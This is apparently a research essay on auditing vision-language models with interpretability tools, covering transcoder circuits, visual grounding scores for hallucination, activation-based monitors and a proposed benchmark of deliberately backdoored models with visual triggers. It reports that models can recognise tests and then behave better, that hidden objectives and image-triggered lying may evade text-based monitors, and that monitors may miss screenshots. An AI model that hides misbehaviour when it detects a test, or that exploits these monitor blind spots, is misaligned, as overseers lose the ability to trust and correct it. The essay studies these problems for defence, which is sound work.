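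Another circuit shows that visual features can determine the answer. The model activated visual features for Mars when it was given a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". When the researchers suppressed these features and activated visual features for Earth instead, the answer changed to Earth. The picture of Mars also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although it contained neither. Text labels might have been enough to identify those associations, since people often write about planets and spacecraft. The researchers made all of these interventions in a version of the model where transcoders replaced some parts, so the original could behave differently.

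The experts could see the images but also had trouble with features that are hard to describe. They could not find consistent themes among the examples from the early layers, which Yang and colleagues believe contain patterns, colours and other subtle properties. Showing images to the labeller therefore reduces the preference for easily named things but doesn't remove it.

Compute is an obstacle too. Each image adds 256 visual tokens and, in the worst case, is no more informative about a feature than a single word. Finding the activating examples for one diagram of about 1,000 features took 20 hours on an H100, a high-end GPU. This makes ready-made text labels tempting, especially for auditors who need many diagrams.

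### Tracing words back to the picture

Some questions about images don't require labels at all. Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, traced words in the model's captions back to patches of the picture. They also used Gemma 3 4B, with 40,960 transcoder features per layer. For a given word, they calculated:

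$$S = \sum_{l,i} f_i^{(l)} \left(d_i^{(l)} \cdot \nabla_{h^{(l)}}\, y\right)$$

Here $f_i^{(l)}$ is the activity of feature $i$ at layer $l$, and $d_i^{(l)}$ is its direction. The gradient $\nabla_{h^{(l)}}\, y$ measures how the word's score $y$ responds to a change in the layer's output $h^{(l)}$. Adding up the contributions for each patch gives a map of the patches that matter most to the word.

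In the examples they show, removing the ten highest-ranked patches lowered the word's probability more when the ranking came from transcoders than from SAEs. The areas highlighted using transcoders also matched the word better. As a check, they paired photographs with questions that don't need one, such as "What is 20 + 30?", and found that removing the highlighted patches had almost no effect. Removing any other patches should have just as little effect, so this result is better evidence that the model doesn't rely on the photograph than that the map is accurate. The circuits are a better check, because they showed hardly any connection between the picture and the answer.

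They then looked for signs of hallucination, where the model describes things that aren't in the picture. They measured five properties of each circuit, such as the distance between connected tokens, for 100 answers that GPT-5 had judged hallucinated and 50 it had judged correct. A simple classifier based on these measures had an AUC of 0.68, meaning it ranked a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one 68% of the time. A classifier that guessed at random averaged 0.55 on the same small sample, so the real improvement may be modest. The distance between tokens could also partly reflect the length of the question or answer.

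Neither text labels nor image labels could have produced this result, because a label doesn't show which patch influenced a word or how a circuit is structured. The type of label matters less for this kind of audit than training the features on images and recording their activity on visual tokens, as the researchers did.

### Features that measure visual support

*Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026) also uses activity instead of labels. Its SAE has three groups of features: one that can be active only on visual tokens, one only on text tokens, and a shared group that can be active on both. Training encourages the shared features to respond to an image and its accompanying text in the same way. No explainer labelled the features, but the researchers describe some themselves, including a shared feature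 for zebras and a text feature for cautious phrases such as "seems to".

To measure how well an image supports an answer, they compare the shared features active on each:

$$\text{Grounding} = \frac{|S_V \cap S_T|}{|S_T|}$$

$S_V$ is the set of shared features active on the image, and $S_T$ is the set active on the answer. If an answer activates 20 shared features and the image activates 15 of them, the score is 0.75. Across 500 photographs, objects that were present had significantly more support of this kind than invented ones.

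Liang and colleagues used the score to choose the better of two answers, then trained vision-language models to prefer it. The table shows the percentage of answers on Object HalBench, a hallucination test, that mentioned at least one object not in the picture.

| Model | Before training | Pairs ranked by GPT-4V | Pairs ranked by grounding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.7% | 43.7% | 18.7% |
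| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.7% | 41.3% | 26.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.0% | 30.3% | 21.0% |

A model can also hallucinate less by mentioning fewer things. On another test, the share of real objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned fell from 51.8% to 48.0%. But when the training pairs came from the model itself, it mentioned 51.0% of real objects, about the same as with an AI judge (50.8%), while hallucinated answers on Object HalBench fell to 23.0%, compared with 42.3% with the judge. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on mentioning fewer objects.

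AI judges may do worse because they respond to wording. When Liang and colleagues added phrases such as "appears to be" to 96 answers without changing the underlying claims, three recent models all gave the answers higher scores. Audits in which an AI model reads only text about an image may have the same problem.

Text labels could not have replaced the grounding score, because they don't record whether a feature is active on the image. But the score doesn't check whether a feature responds to the same thing in text and in images. A feature that responds to the word "umpire" and to pictures of pugs would count as support for an answer about an umpire whenever the picture showed a pug. Training makes such mismatches less likely. Liang and colleagues also tested mainly objects, which are easier to name than colours, textures and spatial relationships.

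### Choosing features to monitor or steer

Auditors also use descriptions to choose what to watch or change while a model is running. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, do this with individual neurons in language models. A Claude agent or a similarity search chooses the neurons, using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions of them and the words they promote. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on examples. Steering the models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

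If someone used text labels to choose which features of a vision-language model to monitor for violence, they would probably choose features that respond to writing about violence. The monitor might miss a violent photograph, and steering the same features might not change how the model reacts to one.

Such tools are becoming more important because a model's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also reports that Anthropic runs monitors in production based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's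 *Technical primer* (2026) describes the strengths and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

Anthropic does not appear to have published results on how these monitors handle images. Published tests of natural language autoencoders, one type of translation tool, cover only text. An agent that browses the web may receive much of its input as screenshots, so monitors that handle images poorly could miss a lot, but nobody outside the company has seen tests that would show whether these do.

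Good results on text may not carry over to images, because an explainer can do well on text by quoting nearby words, and a patch of a photograph often has no words to quote. Bazzani and Mossing tried an autoencoder that reads activations from 12 neighbouring positions. Its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the usual design. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, could recover 64% of the variation in the activations, compared with about 80% for the full autoencoder.

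### Reasons to expect text to be enough

A vision-language model replies in text, even to a question about a picture. If it forms a plan to deceive the user, the plan may be represented the same way whether or not the conversation includes an image. An auditor looking for deception, rather than for a type of image, could then find it with text labels. *Line of Sight* also suggests that much of the information about a picture has moved to the text tokens by the middle layers, where a monitor for text could detect it.

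Tools that work on text have already helped auditors make discoveries that didn't depend on labels for images. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was being tested but didn't mention it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% on Anthropic's tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%.

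Hidden objectives may be especially easy to find in text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations of fine-tuned models with those of the originals. The autoencoders could identify the purpose of the fine-tuning before the model had generated any tokens, and the most informative positions came before the user's prompt. In a vision-language model, such positions would usually come before the image too, so an objective that is always present might show up without any image.

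This argument is weaker for behaviour that depends on a picture. Suppose a model gives false answers only when an image has a certain colour cast. Before the image arrives, the activations may contain little sign of this behaviour. Afterwards, the text tokens may show that the model is about to lie, but the text labels may not explain why. Detecting the lie could be enough for a monitor, but an audit that never included such an image would have nothing to detect.

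Another way to look for hidden reasoning is the J++ lens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*), which translates activations into words. It detects intermediate reasoning steps more reliably than two earlier versions of the method. If a vision-language model turned a visual trigger into a verbal thought, this kind of tool might find the thought. It would be less useful if the trigger led directly to the answer, as the picture of a hand seems to have led to "five".

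Auditors can also test the model's behaviour directly, without labels, by giving it images and checking its answers. This is the simplest protection against bad labels, and it works well when the problem is common or the auditor can guess what triggers it. A rare trigger is much harder to find by chance. If one photograph in 10,000 contains it, an auditor needs about 30,000 random photographs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even then, the test works only if the auditor notices the unusual answer and the model does not detect the test and behave differently.

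### How to measure what an audit misses

Research has shown that text and image summaries often differ, and that visual features can affect a model's answers. One might infer that an audit built on text labels would overlook dangerous behaviour, but no published audit appears to have measured how many problems such labels cause auditors to miss. Behavioural tests might also catch much of what the labels miss.

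*AuditBench* (2026) is a good starting point for measuring the loss. It uses language models with deliberately inserted bad behaviour to test whether an auditing technique would help someone who doesn't know what the behaviour is. The technique's output counts as helpful if it points the auditor towards the right subject, but not if it could apply to any model.

A version for images could use 160 fine-tuned copies of one vision-language model. In 40 copies, a word or phrase would trigger the bad behaviour. In another 40, the trigger would be an object with a common name, such as a traffic cone. In 40 more, it would be something harder to put into words, such as a slight tilt or a surface texture. The last 40 would have no hidden behaviour, to measure how often the auditor raises false alarms.

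The same AI agent would audit every copy several times, starting afresh each time. It would use labels written from text, from images, or from both, and in a further run, labels assigned to the wrong features. A final run would use no labels, only behavioural tests with the same budget of time and images. With 40 copies per group, a success rate near one half would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, small enough to detect a large difference between the types of label.

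The researchers would know each trigger, so they could also find the features that respond to it and check at which step the audit failed. A search might not return those features, a minimum score might exclude them, or the auditor might see them in a circuit diagram and misread them. Repeating the experiment with one SAE trained on text and another trained on both images and text would distinguish failures caused by bad labels from those caused by missing features.

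If image labels helped with traffic cones but not with tilts, the main remaining problem would be finding words for visual properties. If they helped with neither, and behavioural tests still found most of the triggers, auditors would do better to spend money on more test images than on new labels.
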